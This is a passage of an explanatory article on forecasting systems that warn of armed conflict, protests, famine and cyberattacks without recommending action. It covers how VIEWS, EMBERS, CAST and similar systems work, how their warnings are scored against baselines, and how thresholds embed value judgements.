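# Forecasting systems that warn of unrest, cyberattacks and disease outbreaks without recommending action

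## What is a forecasting system that gives no recommendations?

Governments, aid agencies and security teams use computer systems that estimate the chance of a protest, a war, a cyberattack or a disease outbreak. Many of these systems give only an estimate and leave people to decide how to respond. One is VIEWS, the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System, which forecasts deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) developed it with Uppsala University. In late 2025, PRIO published the system's estimate of 4,300 battle deaths in Sudan in 2026, more than double the estimate from a month earlier. Håvard Hegre, who leads the VIEWS team, called it a "warning bell" for anyone working on the country.

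The warning does not recommend a response. An aid agency has to decide for itself whether to move food stocks or pull out staff, and a foreign ministry has to decide whom to press for a ceasefire. Readers also have to judge whether the forecast means the situation is getting better or worse. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program had already counted about 7,200 such deaths in Sudan in 2025 when the forecast came out, so a reader could take 4,300 as an improvement. Hegre instead took the sudden rise in the estimate as a sign that the fighting might get much worse, and added that diplomacy or humanitarian action could still change its course.

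An advisory-only system reports a risk or a probability but neither recommends nor carries out a response. UNDRR's *Early warning system*, an entry in the terminology of the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, defines early warning more broadly. Its definition includes preparedness and gives the purpose as timely action by the people at risk. Under that definition, an advisory-only system is one component, and somebody else has to supply the plan. By contrast, *Using AI to Fight World Hunger* (Swanson, Curtis and colleagues, 2026) describes food-security systems in which AI makes recommendations and triggers pre-approved aid as soon as a crisis begins.

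In practice, the line between forecasting and recommending is not always clear. In *CERES*, Pedersen (2026) describes a famine forecasting service for 43 countries and says that all its outputs are advisory, with no direct link to any relief or funding scheme. But the highest of its three grades is labelled "Emergency Alert", and Pedersen advises users to monitor borderline cases in the second grade as closely as those in the highest. Paying subscribers can also receive top-grade alerts as automatic computer-to-computer messages, which they could use to trigger purchase orders.

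Systems of this kind have existed for about forty years. The American aid agency USAID began funding the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) in 1985. The CIA later funded the Political Instability Task Force, and a system named ICEWS forecast rebellions and political crises by country and month. EMBERS, which began forecasting unrest in Latin America in 2012, made its forecasts for single cities and days. According to The Economist's *AI models are being used to predict conflict*, two decades of attempts to model conflict were disappointing before machine learning and large language models drew data scientists back. VIEWS now has users at the UN Development Programme and the EU's diplomatic service. *A review and comparison of conflict early warning systems* (Rød, Gåsste and Hegre, 2024) found that existing systems differ considerably in key parameters, but that there is a large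 overlap in the countries they place at highest risk.

### From detection to trigger

Warning systems produce several kinds of output, each leaving less for a person to decide than the one before. The table illustrates them with an invented example of cholera in two neighbouring districts, Upper and Lower Kesto.

| Output | What the user receives | What the user still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
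| Detection | Clinics in Upper Kesto have been treating cholera patients since Monday. | Whether it will spread, and everything after that |
| Forecast | The chance that cholera reaches Lower Kesto within 30 days is 30%. | Whether 30% is high enough to matter, and what to do |
| Risk score | Lower Kesto scores 8 out of 10, third among 60 districts. | What an 8 means, and what to do |
| Alert | The health ministry gets a message, because 30% is above the threshold of 25%. | What to do |
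| Recommendation | "Send vaccine to Lower Kesto this week." | Whether to comply |
| Trigger | A relief fund releases $200,000 for vaccination, under a rule that its members agreed in January. | Nothing, unless someone steps in |

An advisory-only system can produce any of the first four. Detection concerns an event that has already begun, while a forecast concerns one that has not happened yet. A risk score ranks places or threats, usually without showing the probability, so an 8 out of 10 could mean a 30% chance or a 3% chance. Some warnings include neither a score nor a probability. In November 2026 FEWS NET projected Emergency conditions, the fourth of five phases on the international scale of food insecurity, for parts of northern Ethiopia from February 2027. allAfrica's *Drought, Conflict Threaten Emergency-Level Food Insecurity in Tigray, Amhara, Afar* describes the outlook as a scenario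 built from failed rains, late harvests and renewed fighting. The scenario gives readers detailed reasons to expect hunger but no number they can check afterwards.

Other people can also move an estimate down the table after it is published, without changing the estimate itself. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, explains to its security staff that the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives the probability that someone will try to exploit a particular software flaw in the next 30 days. Xavier Mertens, a security specialist, turned this forecast into an alert by publishing a script that fetches the probability and labels the flaw critical at 0.90 or above, high from 0.50, medium from 0.10 and low below that. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, goes further and shows users how to use EPSS rankings to adjust the output of a decision model, which rates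 how urgently a security team should act.

### The common pipeline

Most of these systems process their data in a similar sequence of steps, though the names vary. *EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016) calls them ingestion, enrichment, modelling and selection.

A forecasting system first collects data. EMBERS uses news, social media posts, food prices and exchange rates, while CERES uses rainfall, vegetation, conflict events, cereal prices and food surveys. The system then turns the data into events and measurements that a model can use. For text, this means working out which town an article is about and which date "next Saturday" refers to. For satellite and survey data, it means putting everything on the same map grid and calendar.

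A model then converts the measurements into an estimate. CERES, for example, reduces each country's situation to a handful of stress values between 0 and 1, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results to a constant. A country already in Phase 3, or Crisis, has a phase stress of 0.50. If its overall stress is 0.45 and every other input is zero, the sum is −2.10 + (5.80 × 0.45) + (2.40 × 0.50) = 1.71. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−1.71), converts that sum into a probability of about 85% that the country will be in Phase 3 or worse within 90 days. Pedersen set the weights by judgement after reviewing the literature and 87 past cases, so the reliability of the 85% estimate depends on that judgement.

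Many systems combine several models. In EMBERS, one model searches for explicit calls to protest, another tracks changes in the words people use to complain on Twitter, and a third uses economic and political indicators. The designers tuned each model to give few false warnings and relied on the whole set to catch most events. A filter then merges duplicate warnings and suppresses weak ones before the rest reach an analyst.

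The forecasts analysts receive can be quite specific. One EMBERS message forecast a violent protest in Caracas on 18 February 2014 by people working in business, over economic policy, and cited an article from the previous day as evidence. It listed likely reasons and leading figures but recommended no action. Government agencies that commission forecasts usually have people vet the inputs and the result as a further check. No one had done this when The Economist asked the think-tank RAND for a forecast on Iran in 2026, and RAND's new system gave a 20% chance that the regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of the year.

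### Measuring whether the warnings are any good

Precision is the share of warnings that came true, and recall is the share of events that the system warned of. (Specialists in software flaws call them efficiency and coverage.) Both depend more than most people expect on the base rate, which is how often the event happens.

Suppose a system covers 1,000 district-months (one district for one month each), 10 of which see an outbreak of violence. With a recall of 80%, it catches 8 of the 10 outbreaks. If it also raises a false alarm in 5% of the 990 quiet district-months, it issues about 50 false warnings. Only 8 of its roughly 58 warnings are correct, a precision of about 14%. If violence struck 200 of the 1,000 district-months instead, the same system would issue 160 correct warnings and 40 false ones, a precision of 80%. Overall accuracy doesn't help in judging the system, because in the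 first case one that never warned of anything would be right 99% of the time, compared with about 95% for the one that catches 8 of the 10 outbreaks.

The same pattern appears in a real model from Water, Peace and Security, a partnership that forecasts conflict in Africa and parts of Asia. The partnership defines a conflict as organised violence that kills at least 10 people in a region over 12 months. On past data, the model found more than 9 in 10 of the conflicts already under way, and fewer than 1% of those forecasts were false. It found 6 in 10 emerging conflicts, which are rarer and harder to predict, and around 80% of those forecasts were false. The summary in WRI's *Leveraging Water Data in a Machine Learning–Based Model for Forecasting Violent Conflict*, the technical note behind the model, gives only combined figures of 86% of conflicts captured and half of the conflict predictions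 wrong, which describe neither group well.

Lead time is the time between a warning and the event, but studies differ on when they stop counting. Muthiah and colleagues count until newspapers report the protest. An alert sent after the protest but before the report can therefore count as a success, although it is closer to detection than to forecasting.

If a system states probabilities, they can also be checked for calibration, which means that events given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. This check requires many forecasts. Pedersen's plan for CERES requires 500 before anyone compares stated and observed frequencies. The system's full name includes the word "calibrated", but this was a goal that Pedersen had not yet shown it to meet.

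The Brier score puts the quality of a set of probabilities into one number. It is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. When events are rare, even an uninformative forecast can score well. A forecast of zero for each of the 1,000 district-months above would score 0.01. A score therefore means little without a baseline, a simple rule that the system must beat to be worth using. *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024) lists four baselines from a forecasting competition that the VIEWS team ran. One predicts no deaths anywhere, another centres its prediction on last month's deaths,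 and the other two draw on the past 12 and the past 240 months. The conflict monitor ACLED shows users every forecast next to a moving average for the same place, according to its *CAST methodology*.

The choice of baseline can make a system look better than it is. CERES gave Phase 3 or worse a probability of between 89% and 96% in four past food crises. All four reached that level, and CERES's mean Brier score was 0.0066. Pedersen compares this with 0.2275 for a baseline that always states 65%. But that baseline would score 0.2275 across many cases in which the event happens 65% of the time. On these four crises it would score (1 − 0.65)², or 0.1225. A stronger baseline, which uses only the phase a country is already in, scored 0.0494. Pedersen set the weights knowing how all four crises had ended, and so offers the result only as a check that the model is not broken, without claiming that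 it shows skill on future cases.

### The judgement inside a threshold

An alert reflects a value judgement as well as a forecast, because someone has chosen how probable an event must be before the alert goes out. Suppose a missed event does harm M and a needless response does harm F. If the event has probability p, the expected harm is p × M from staying silent and (1 − p) × F from warning, so warning does less harm on average once p rises above F/(F + M). The threshold should be 10% if a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, and 50% if the two are equally harmful. Whoever sets the threshold has therefore judged which errors matter more, whether or not they wrote the judgement down.

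Water, Peace and Security's designers write that they would rather forecast a conflict that never comes than miss one that does, and they compare the model to a medical screening test whose positive results need a second look. That choice partly explains the high share of false warnings about emerging conflicts. Pedersen likewise argues that a missed famine does more harm than a false alarm, yet CERES issues its top alert when the chance of Phase 4 or worse reaches 50%, the threshold that suits cases where the two errors are equally harmful. The system favours recall only through a second rule, which issues the same alert, whatever the probability, when three or more kinds of indicator are well above their regional norms.

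EMBERS let its users choose how to balance recall against precision. Some analysts set it for high recall and sifted the many warnings themselves. Others studied one country or one hypothesis and wanted fewer, more reliable warnings. The choice still involves a value judgement, but the users who make it also have to deal with the resulting errors.

### Why designers stop at advice

One reason for giving no recommendations is legitimacy. The U.S. Intelligence Community states that it "does not make policy recommendations", and its standards require analysis that is objective and independent of political considerations. An analyst who argues for a policy has a stake in the facts that support it, which gives officials who dislike the policy a reason to distrust those facts. The separation is only partial, since the same standards also call for analysts to address the implications of what they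 report.

A related reason is that a person with the authority to send in troops or move food stocks should be accountable for that decision. This also suits the people who build the systems, because somebody else is responsible for what happens next. Muthiah and colleagues accept that both democratic and non-democratic governments could abuse forecasts of unrest, but they see the remedy as transparent and accountable government rather than limits on the science.

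The remaining reason for giving no recommendations is that the model lacks information about causes. Forecasting a conflict requires only patterns that tend to come before conflicts, but recommending a response requires knowing what effect each possible response would have. Water, Peace and Security states that its tool is not meant to show what causes conflict. The tool still highlights droughts and heavy rains because its audience is interested in water projects. This draws attention to water-related responses without evidence that they would prevent violence.

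People close to the situation may also have information that the model lacked. RAND's system, for example, made its estimate for Iran without classified intelligence. FIRST, the organisation behind EPSS, tells users that evidence of attackers already exploiting a flaw overrides the score. Risk Based Prioritization's *Introduction to EPSS* quotes this rule.

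## How well can unrest and armed conflict be forecast?

EMBERS left an unusually good record for judging forecasts of unrest, because it sent its warnings before the events and an outside organisation scored them. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, paid for the system, and a partnership of universities and companies centred on Virginia Tech built it. From November 2012 it emailed its warnings to IARPA and to MITRE, the research contractor that scored them. By early 2014 it was sending about 40 a day, covering ten Latin American countries. According to *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014), the region suited the project because protests happen there every day, the press covers them well and many people use social media. The results may not apply to a country with a weak press or little open protest.

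EMBERS was also far more specific than its predecessor ICEWS, whose records of political events it used as one of its own inputs.

### Five models and a filter

Each EMBERS alert stated who would protest, what about, where and when, with a probability attached. Five models produced these alerts independently.

The planned-protest model searched news, blogs, tweets and Facebook event pages for phrases such as "plan to strike" in several languages. In running text, it kept a match only if the same sentence mentioned a future date. It excluded tweets with fewer than 20 retweets.

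The volume model used regression to estimate the probability of unrest in the country. Its inputs included daily counts of tweets that contained at least three terms from a list of 614 words, 192 phrases and the names of public figures. It also used daily counts from news and blogs, exchange rates, records of political events and the number of people using Tor, software that hides a user's identity and location.

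A fixed list of words cannot cover grievances that arise after it is written, so another model built its own list. It started with a few words such as "protest" and "march", collected the tweets that contained them, ranked the other words in those tweets and searched again with the highest-ranked ones. The list stabilized after three to five rounds. In Venezuela in 2014, this method picked up protests over a shortage of toilet paper.

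The cascade model tracked conversations as they spread on Twitter. If someone tweeted about a topic and a follower soon did too, the follower joined the "cascade", and the model then checked the follower's own followers. It used the cascade's size and duration to estimate the probability of a protest on that topic the next day. *Forecasting Social Unrest Using Activity Cascades* (Cadena, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2015) applied the idea to Brazil, Mexico and Venezuela.

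The last model used only past events, not current signals. It counted how often each combination of place, grievance, type of protester and day of the week had occurred in the past three months. It issued a forecast, two weeks ahead, for each combination that had occurred at least twice.

A "fusion and suppression" stage then combined the five streams into one. It discarded exact duplicates, and if two alerts differed only by a day or two, it treated one as an update of the other. It filled fields that the models had left blank with likely values based on past protests, and could replace an improbable city with a more likely one nearby. Finally, it estimated the score each alert would receive and suppressed those below a threshold, which analysts adjusted to trade recall against precision. The designers had trained this last step on past matches between alerts and MITRE's list, so EMBERS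 was optimized for MITRE's scoring as well as for forecasting protests.

### How MITRE scored an alert

MITRE's analysts read the main newspapers of the ten countries and compiled a monthly list of protests, which they called the Gold Standard Report. An alert could earn up to one point each for who, what, where and when. Muthiah and colleagues give a worked example from Brazil:

| | Alert sent on 3 March 2013 | Protest on MITRE's list | Score |
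|---|---|---|---|
| Who | People in education | People in education | 1.0 |
| What | Non-violent protest over jobs and wages | Non-violent protest over housing | 0.66 |
| When | 10 March | 8 March | 0.71 |
| Where | Curitiba, Paraná | Matinhos, Paraná, 84.5 km away | 0.72 |
| Total | | | 3.09 out of 4 |

The "what" score gives equal weight to whether there is unrest, the reason for it and whether it turns violent. This alert got the reason wrong, so it scored 0.33 + 0 + 0.33. The date score is 1 minus the error in days divided by 7, here 1 − 2/7. The location score is 1 minus the distance divided by 300 km, here 1 − 84.5/300.

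The alert got the protest's town, day and grievance wrong but still scored 77% of the available marks. Newspapers reported the protest on 9 March, which gave the alert a lead time of six days, even though it had forecast the protest for 10 March.

MITRE also had to match alerts to protests. An alert and a protest could be paired if both concerned the same country, the forecast date was within seven days of the protest and the alert went out before the newspaper report. A stricter version also required the predicted and actual locations to be within 300 km of each other. From all eligible pairs in a month, an algorithm chose the set with the highest total score, using each alert and each protest at most once. Unmatched alerts lowered precision, and unmatched protests lowered recall.

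These rules are generous. Under the looser version, an alert could have the wrong city, grievance and type of protester, be wrong about whether the protest would be violent, miss the date by a week and still count towards precision, with a quality score of about 0.67. The algorithm also paired alerts with protests after the fact, in the way that gave EMBERS the best score. Ramakrishnan and colleagues tried a version that had to keep the paired alerts and protests in the same date order. Scores fell, but EMBERS still did better than a simple comparison model.

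### Three years of results

IARPA set targets that rose each year. The table gives each target with the result that EMBERS achieved.

| Measure | Month 12: target / result | Month 24: target / result | Month 36: target / result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean lead time (days) | 1 / 3.89 | 3 / 7.54 | 7 / 9.76 |
| Mean probability score | 0.60 / 0.72 | 0.70 / 0.89 | 0.85 / 0.88 |
| Mean quality score (out of 4) | 3.0 / 2.57 | 3.25 / 3.1 | 3.5 / 3.4 |
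| Recall | 0.50 / 0.80 | 0.65 / 0.65 | 0.80 / 0.79 |
| Precision | 0.50 / 0.59 | 0.65 / 0.94 | 0.80 / 0.87 |

By month 36, EMBERS had far exceeded its targets for lead time and precision but fell slightly short on recall. It never met its target for quality, which required getting all four details right at once.

The probability score is less impressive than it looks, because giving every alert the same probability would have scored higher. The score is 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better. At month 36, 87% of alerts found a match. Giving every alert a probability of 87% would have scored 1 − (0.87 × 0.13), or about 0.89, slightly above the 0.88 that EMBERS achieved. The same calculation gives 0.76 for month 12 and 0.94 for month 24, also above the actual results. Ramakrishnan and colleagues did find that alerts with higher probabilities matched more often, so the probabilities carried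 some information, though the average score doesn't show it.

### How much was skill?

Loose matching helps any system that sends many alerts about countries with many protests. Comparing the system with a simple model scored by the same rules allows for this. Ramakrishnan and colleagues built a base-rate model that issued alerts according to how often each kind of protest had happened in the past three months. EMBERS beat its quality score by about 0.4 points under the looser rules and by 1.0 under the 300 km limit. In the month they report in most detail, EMBERS averaged 3.11, so with a margin of 0.4 the base-rate model would have scored about 2.7. A list of recent protests was therefore enough to get most of the quality score under the looser rules. The wider margin under the 300 km limit suggests that much of what EMBERS added was predicting where in a country protests would happen.

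In that same month, alerts from the EMBERS model that used only past protests had an average quality score of 3.0, the same as the cascade model's and higher than the other three models'. This model had an easy task, because quality scores cover only alerts that matched a real protest and it predicted repeats of the most regular ones. Still, the more complex models did not describe protests any better. They were useful mainly because they predicted different protests, and combining the models raised recall.

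Between April and November 2013, EMBERS produced almost twice as many perfect scores of 4.0 as the base-rate model. It also scored higher in unusual months, by nearly 0.5 points during large uprisings, but the two scored about the same in ordinary months such as November 2013.

Muthiah and colleagues also compared EMBERS with the base-rate model on 13 surprising episodes, including Brazil's protests of June 2013 and Venezuela's of early 2014. EMBERS consistently caught more of the protests in these episodes. The comparison is a little unfair to the base-rate model, because that model used only data from the previous three months, and an episode counted as surprising if it departed sharply from the pattern of those months.

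Lead time was the easiest target to meet, which surprised the designers. They attributed this to large protests that unions, parties and student groups advertise, sometimes weeks ahead. Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that quality fell as lead time grew, then rose again at the longest lead times because Facebook event pages gave the details in advance. Finding such announcements in several languages and working out the place and date helps an analyst who follows ten countries, but it is closer to listing scheduled events than to predicting spontaneous unrest.

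The designers also removed some of the data sources to see what each contributed:

| Sources removed | Quality | Lead time | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News and blogs | −16% | −55% | +35% | −14% |
| Social media | +8% | +30% | +79% | −33% |

Without social media, EMBERS caught a third fewer protests but improved on every other measure. News and blogs supplied the long lead times, because calls to protest tended to appear there. If the reported changes are relative, the 79% rise in precision is possible only from a starting point of 56% or lower, so this test cannot have used the settings that gave 87% precision at month 36. The direction of each effect is more informative than its size. Social media may also be a worse source now. Jack Rooney, who runs an intelligence firm in Dubai, told The Economist in 2026 that disinformation campaigns are making it less useful for prediction.

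### What EMBERS missed

In June 2013 the Brazilian government raised public transport fares from R$3 to R$3.20, and protests over the increase grew into the largest in the country's recent history. EMBERS missed the start of the protests but forecast the huge growth in their number and their spread across the country. On 26 June it issued an alert for Fortaleza, where about 5,000 protesters clashed with police near a football stadium the next day. About 68% of its alerts in this period came from its planned-protest model, which could detect the announcements people were making of further protests after the first marches.

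In March 2015, about a million Brazilians protested against corruption and demanded the removal of President Dilma Rousseff. EMBERS picked up the beginning of the protests but missed their sudden growth because it had trouble reading dates in Portuguese. Earlier that year, its engineers had switched to new software for reading dates in text. The software didn't support Portuguese, so they translated its Spanish rules, but the translation didn't work well enough. For example, a sentence published on 1 February said that demonstrators would return in "catorze dias" (fourteen days), but the software didn't identify the date as 15 February. The planned-protest model depended on dates, so it missed many calls to protest. Language experts later corrected the rules.

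On 1 December 2014 Mexicans protested across the country over the disappearance of 43 students. EMBERS had forecast a nationwide protest for that day but did not identify the cities, so it badly underestimated the number of events. The organisers had picked the anniversary of President Enrique Peña Nieto's inauguration and spread the date as the hashtag #1Dmx, which EMBERS could not recognise as a date.

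Muthiah and colleagues sort unrest by whether its cause and its timing are known beforehand:

| | Cause known | Cause unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Timing known** | Planned protests, such as a union march | Recurring events, such as clashes after Friday prayers |
| **Timing unknown** | Spontaneous protests, such as Brazil in June 2013 | "Black swans", such as the rise of Islamic State |

The failures in Brazil in 2015 and Mexico in 2014 belong in the top left corner, because somebody had published the date and better text processing would have caught it. That would not have helped with the Brazilian protests of June 2013. Plenty of people knew that Brazilians were angry about corruption and public services, but a forecaster would also have had to know that a rise of 20 centavos would set off mass protest when many other irritations had not. Muthiah and colleagues leave the modelling of such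 triggers to future research. They doubt that anyone can forecast the beginning of events in the bottom right corner, although a system might track their momentum afterwards.

### How VIEWS and CAST forecast armed conflict

Protest organisers advertise to draw a crowd, but armed groups usually hide their plans, so forecasters of war have had to rely on slower and less direct evidence. Some are trying to get more direct evidence. The Soufan Centre, a non-profit in New York, seeks undercover access to group chats run by organisations that advocate political violence, and a university of the German armed forces in Munich is adding satellite, drone and surveillance images to a forecasting hub for the defence ministry.

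VIEWS estimates the number of deaths in fighting that involves a state, as the Uppsala Conflict Data Program will eventually record them. It does this month by month for whole countries around the world, and in Africa and the Middle East also for squares of half a degree, about 55 km across near the equator. It combines separate models, each built on a theme such as the history of conflict, physical geography or social conditions. Hegre, the project's leader, says that oil and diamonds, for example, raise the risk because successful rebels can expect to profit from them.

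The conflict monitor ACLED runs a system called CAST, which predicts numbers of events rather than deaths, up to six months ahead. ACLED pays about 150 researchers to record riots, crackdowns, gang warfare and attacks around the world, and CAST combines their records with indicators such as infant mortality and peace talks. For July 2023, CAST predicted two battles, four attacks on civilians and no bombings in the Brazilian state of Ceará, where criminal factions had been fighting. All three numbers were right, but this example was picked afterwards, so it doesn't show how often CAST is accurate. ACLED's chief data scientist, Katayoun Kishi, says the model works well where good data exist. UN agencies and the Dutch foreign ministry use CAST.

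### The VIEWS competitions

The best evidence on accuracy comes from two competitions that the VIEWS team organised. The first asked researchers to predict changes in the number of deaths. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model that always predicted no change beat most of the entries on common measures. The sophisticated models were particularly bad at predicting conflict in places that had been peaceful.

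Part of the trouble was that contestants had to give a single number. A 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 60% chance of two deaths both average 1.2 deaths, but an aid agency would want to know which it faced. The second competition therefore asked for a range of possible death counts with a probability for each. By the end of June 2024, thirteen teams had submitted 24 sets of monthly forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025, using data that ended in April 2024. The organisers stored them securely until the outcomes were known, so no team could change its forecasts after seeing the results.

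The main measure was the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that x people or fewer will die, y is the number who died, and 1[x ≥ y] equals 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. The score measures the gap between the forecast and a perfect one that put all its probability on the right number, so a lower score is better.

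Which of two conflict forecasts scores better can depend on how often deaths occur in the test cases. Suppose forecast A gives a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 101 deaths, while forecast B gives a 50% chance of none and a 50% chance of 120. Lower scores are better. If nobody dies, A scores 1.01 and B scores 30. If 101 people die, A scores 81.81 and B still scores 30. Hegre and colleagues average one case of each, so B does better, at 30 against 41.41. But if the 101 deaths occur in only one month out of a hundred and nobody dies in the others, A does better, averaging about 1.8 against B's 30. Months without deaths make up 87% of the observations for countries and 99% of those for grid squares.

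The CRPS also gives large wars much more weight than small ones. A forecast of no deaths anywhere had an average score of 56.84 for countries in 2018–2023, which is the mean number of deaths per country per month. A war that kills thousands a month can dominate that average, while a new conflict that kills 30 people hardly affects it.

PRIO reported that, as of February 2025, a benchmark called Conflictology led both the country and local rankings. At country level, Conflictology treats the death counts from the past 12 months as 12 equally likely outcomes for each future month. If a country had eleven months with no deaths and one with 60, Conflictology gives a one-in-twelve chance of 60 deaths and an eleven-in-twelve chance of none. If the country had no deaths all year, it gives a 100% chance of no deaths, so it cannot forecast a new conflict there. It was still ahead of every team. The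 organisers had added it after the competition began, so they treated it as a point of reference rather than an official standard to beat.

One of the closest challengers at the local level was a team from the German armed forces' university in Munich. In *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2026) report that their models beat benchmarks built from conflict history on three measures, with very few exceptions. The margins were tiny in absolute terms, but the team simulated forecasts of varying accuracy and found that, because the data contain so many zeros, even a small difference in score probably reflects a sizeable difference in quality. Their models clearly outperformed the benchmarks when the comparison included only countries and years with some violence. Modern methods therefore do improve on forecasts based only on past deaths, and the improvement is largest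 where there is already fighting.

### Why past conflict predicts best

Von der Maase (2025), in *The Currents of Conflict*, tested how well conflict can be forecast from its history alone. The model used only the dates, places and death tolls of earlier fighting in Africa. It fitted smooth curves to the rise and fall of violence in each grid square and its neighbours, then extended them 36 months ahead. Von der Maase compared the results for 2015–2017 with those of the 2019 version of VIEWS, which used hundreds of additional variables.

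The history-only model had an AUC of 0.93, meaning that it would rank a randomly chosen square and month with conflict above one without conflict 93% of the time. Its average precision, which summarises precision across all possible thresholds, was much lower, at 0.27, because conflict is rare and even a good ranking puts many peaceful squares near the top. A random ranking would score only about 0.01 or less. The best combined VIEWS model was marginally better over the full 36 months, but the history-only model was better over the first three.

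Past war should predict future war for several reasons. Fighting leaves behind weapons, grievances, veterans who struggle to return to civilian life and people who profit from violence. It also drives away money and skilled workers, which makes the area poorer and makes it easier to recruit for the next rebellion. Fighters and weapons also cross into neighbouring areas. Research that von der Maase reviews found that a past conflict was still detectable in a country's risk of conflict as much as 25 years later.

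The other reason has to do with the data. Poverty, terrain and political exclusion raise the risk of war, but they change so slowly that they can help identify a dangerous province but not the month when violence will start. For many countries, nobody publishes local or monthly figures on them. Records of past violence are often the only data that are both local and up to date. They also reflect things that nobody has measured, such as the strength of a rebel group, because these have already led to deaths. According to Mittermaier and colleagues, current systems are much better at finding places at risk than at predicting when violence will break out.

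### Why onset is so hard

An onset is by definition the case in which recent local history gives no warning. Basarkar, Kendall and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict Forecasting via Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes*, examine a version of this problem. Their baseline method describes a country as being in one of a few states, such as peace or war, and estimates the chance of moving between them by counting past moves:

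chance of moving from peace to war = (past moves from peace to war) / (past months at peace)

If the country has been at peace throughout the record, the top of the fraction is zero, and the model forecasts permanent peace with complete certainty. A forecaster can avoid this absurd result by using data from other countries, and most large systems do train on many countries at once. But the forecast then depends on knowing which countries are similar in the ways that matter.

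Nobody is very sure how well unrest and armed conflict can be forecast. Decades of research have identified conditions that make war more likely, but no combination of them guarantees it, and countries in very similar situations have had very different outcomes. New wars are also rare, so a model has few examples from which to learn a complicated pattern, and those examples may be out of date by the time the model is used. The decision to fight may depend on a few people whose intentions appear in no dataset and who may even change their plans in response to a forecast.

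The low base rate then makes whatever signal there is hard to use, because false alarms can easily outnumber correct warnings.

Corrado Scognamillo, who works in the crisis-risk unit of the UN Development Programme, told The Economist that his team finds only three publicly available models useful, including VIEWS and CAST, and only after conflict has begun. He considers all models unreliable for predicting the onset of a new conflict. He thinks the data often miss what sets off a crisis. For example, a change in how people perceive inequality may be more explosive than a rise in inequality itself. EMBERS had the same difficulty with Brazilian bus fares. The problem is worse for war, because wars are much rarer than protests and the people who start them don't announce the date in advance.

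Forecasts of onset can still have some value. An agency that can monitor 50 districts might reasonably accept 40 false alarms to get early notice of 10 conflicts, but evacuating staff from all 50 would be a mistake. Probability distributions also help, because they can show a 2% chance of a very deadly war in a place where the most likely outcome is no deaths.

### RAND's forecast for Iran

RAND completed its Integrated Strategic Forecasting system (ISF) in February 2026. Anthony Vassalo, RAND's head of prediction technology, calls it "the better crystal ball" that policymakers have long wanted. According to The Economist, the system estimated in the spring that Iran's regime had a 20% chance of collapsing or being replaced by the end of the year, higher than many experts would have given.

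RAND produced the forecast during an uneasy truce, after the United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran at the end of February and their strikes had killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, within the first 24 hours. O'Connor (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that in late November Khamenei's son was leading the country and Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. With about five weeks of the forecast period left, the regime had neither collapsed nor been replaced.

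If the regime survives to the end of December, that will be very weak evidence about ISF. Someone who began the year equally inclined to believe RAND's 20% chance of the regime falling and a sceptic's 5% should end it only 54% confident in the sceptic, because survival has a probability of 80% on RAND's figure and 95% on the sceptic's (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80)). RAND would get a Brier score of 0.04 and the sceptic 0.0025, but one pair of scores is not enough to choose between forecasters. That would take at least dozens of forecasts, on questions fixed in advance, with a clear rule for what counts as a regime being "replaced". The rule matters because some readers would call the succession from father to son a change of regime and others a continuation.

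RAND also collected forecasts from people through the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which has now ended. Several thousand analysts, specialists and members of the public estimated the chances of political and technological events, and RAND combined their answers. In the RAND paper *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) present forecasting as an addition to the methods intelligence analysts already use rather than a replacement for them.

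### Language models

ForecastBench, a non-profit that assesses general-purpose forecasting models, uses ACLED's data for some of its tests. A language model can read the previous day's news and doesn't need separate training for each country, which might help with the triggers that statistical models miss. But on conflict questions it faces the same difficulty as the entries in the VIEWS competitions. The level of violence in most places stays about the same from one month to the next, so a high score means little unless the model also beats a forecast of no change. A model that beats that forecast only in existing wars has not solved the problem of predicting new ones.

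Language models can also affect forecasts by turning news reports into the event records that other systems depend on. In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) had models sort descriptions of 1,000 events from Nigeria and 1,000 from Cameroon into six types (battles, violence against civilians, explosions, protests, riots and strategic developments), then compared the results with ACLED's labels. Four small general-purpose models matched ACLED's label for 65–79% of the Nigerian events and 62–70% of the Cameroonian ones. Two models with further training on about 81,000 African events matched it for 94–97%.

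Gemma, one of the general-purpose models, labelled 18% of battles as violence against civilians but never labelled such violence as a battle. Adding a phrase that cast an armed group as illegitimate changed as many as two-thirds of the labels in Cameroon. The extra training removed most of this sensitivity to wording, but not a tendency to treat the same conduct differently depending on whether state forces or other armed groups carried it out.

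These models have between 3 and 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading ones, so their error rates don't show how well the best systems could do. Coding errors like theirs could still end up in a forecast. CAST predicts battles and attacks on civilians separately and relies heavily on past counts of each. If a language model recorded battles as attacks on civilians, a system like CAST would forecast too few battles and too many attacks on civilians. Checking the forecasts against the same faulty records would not reveal the error.

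## Can cyberattacks be forecast?

Attempts to forecast attacks on a single organisation, such as a hospital, have struggled to beat simple estimates based on its past attacks. Forecasts of which known software flaws attackers will exploit work much better, though they still miss many serious cases.

### Warning a single organisation

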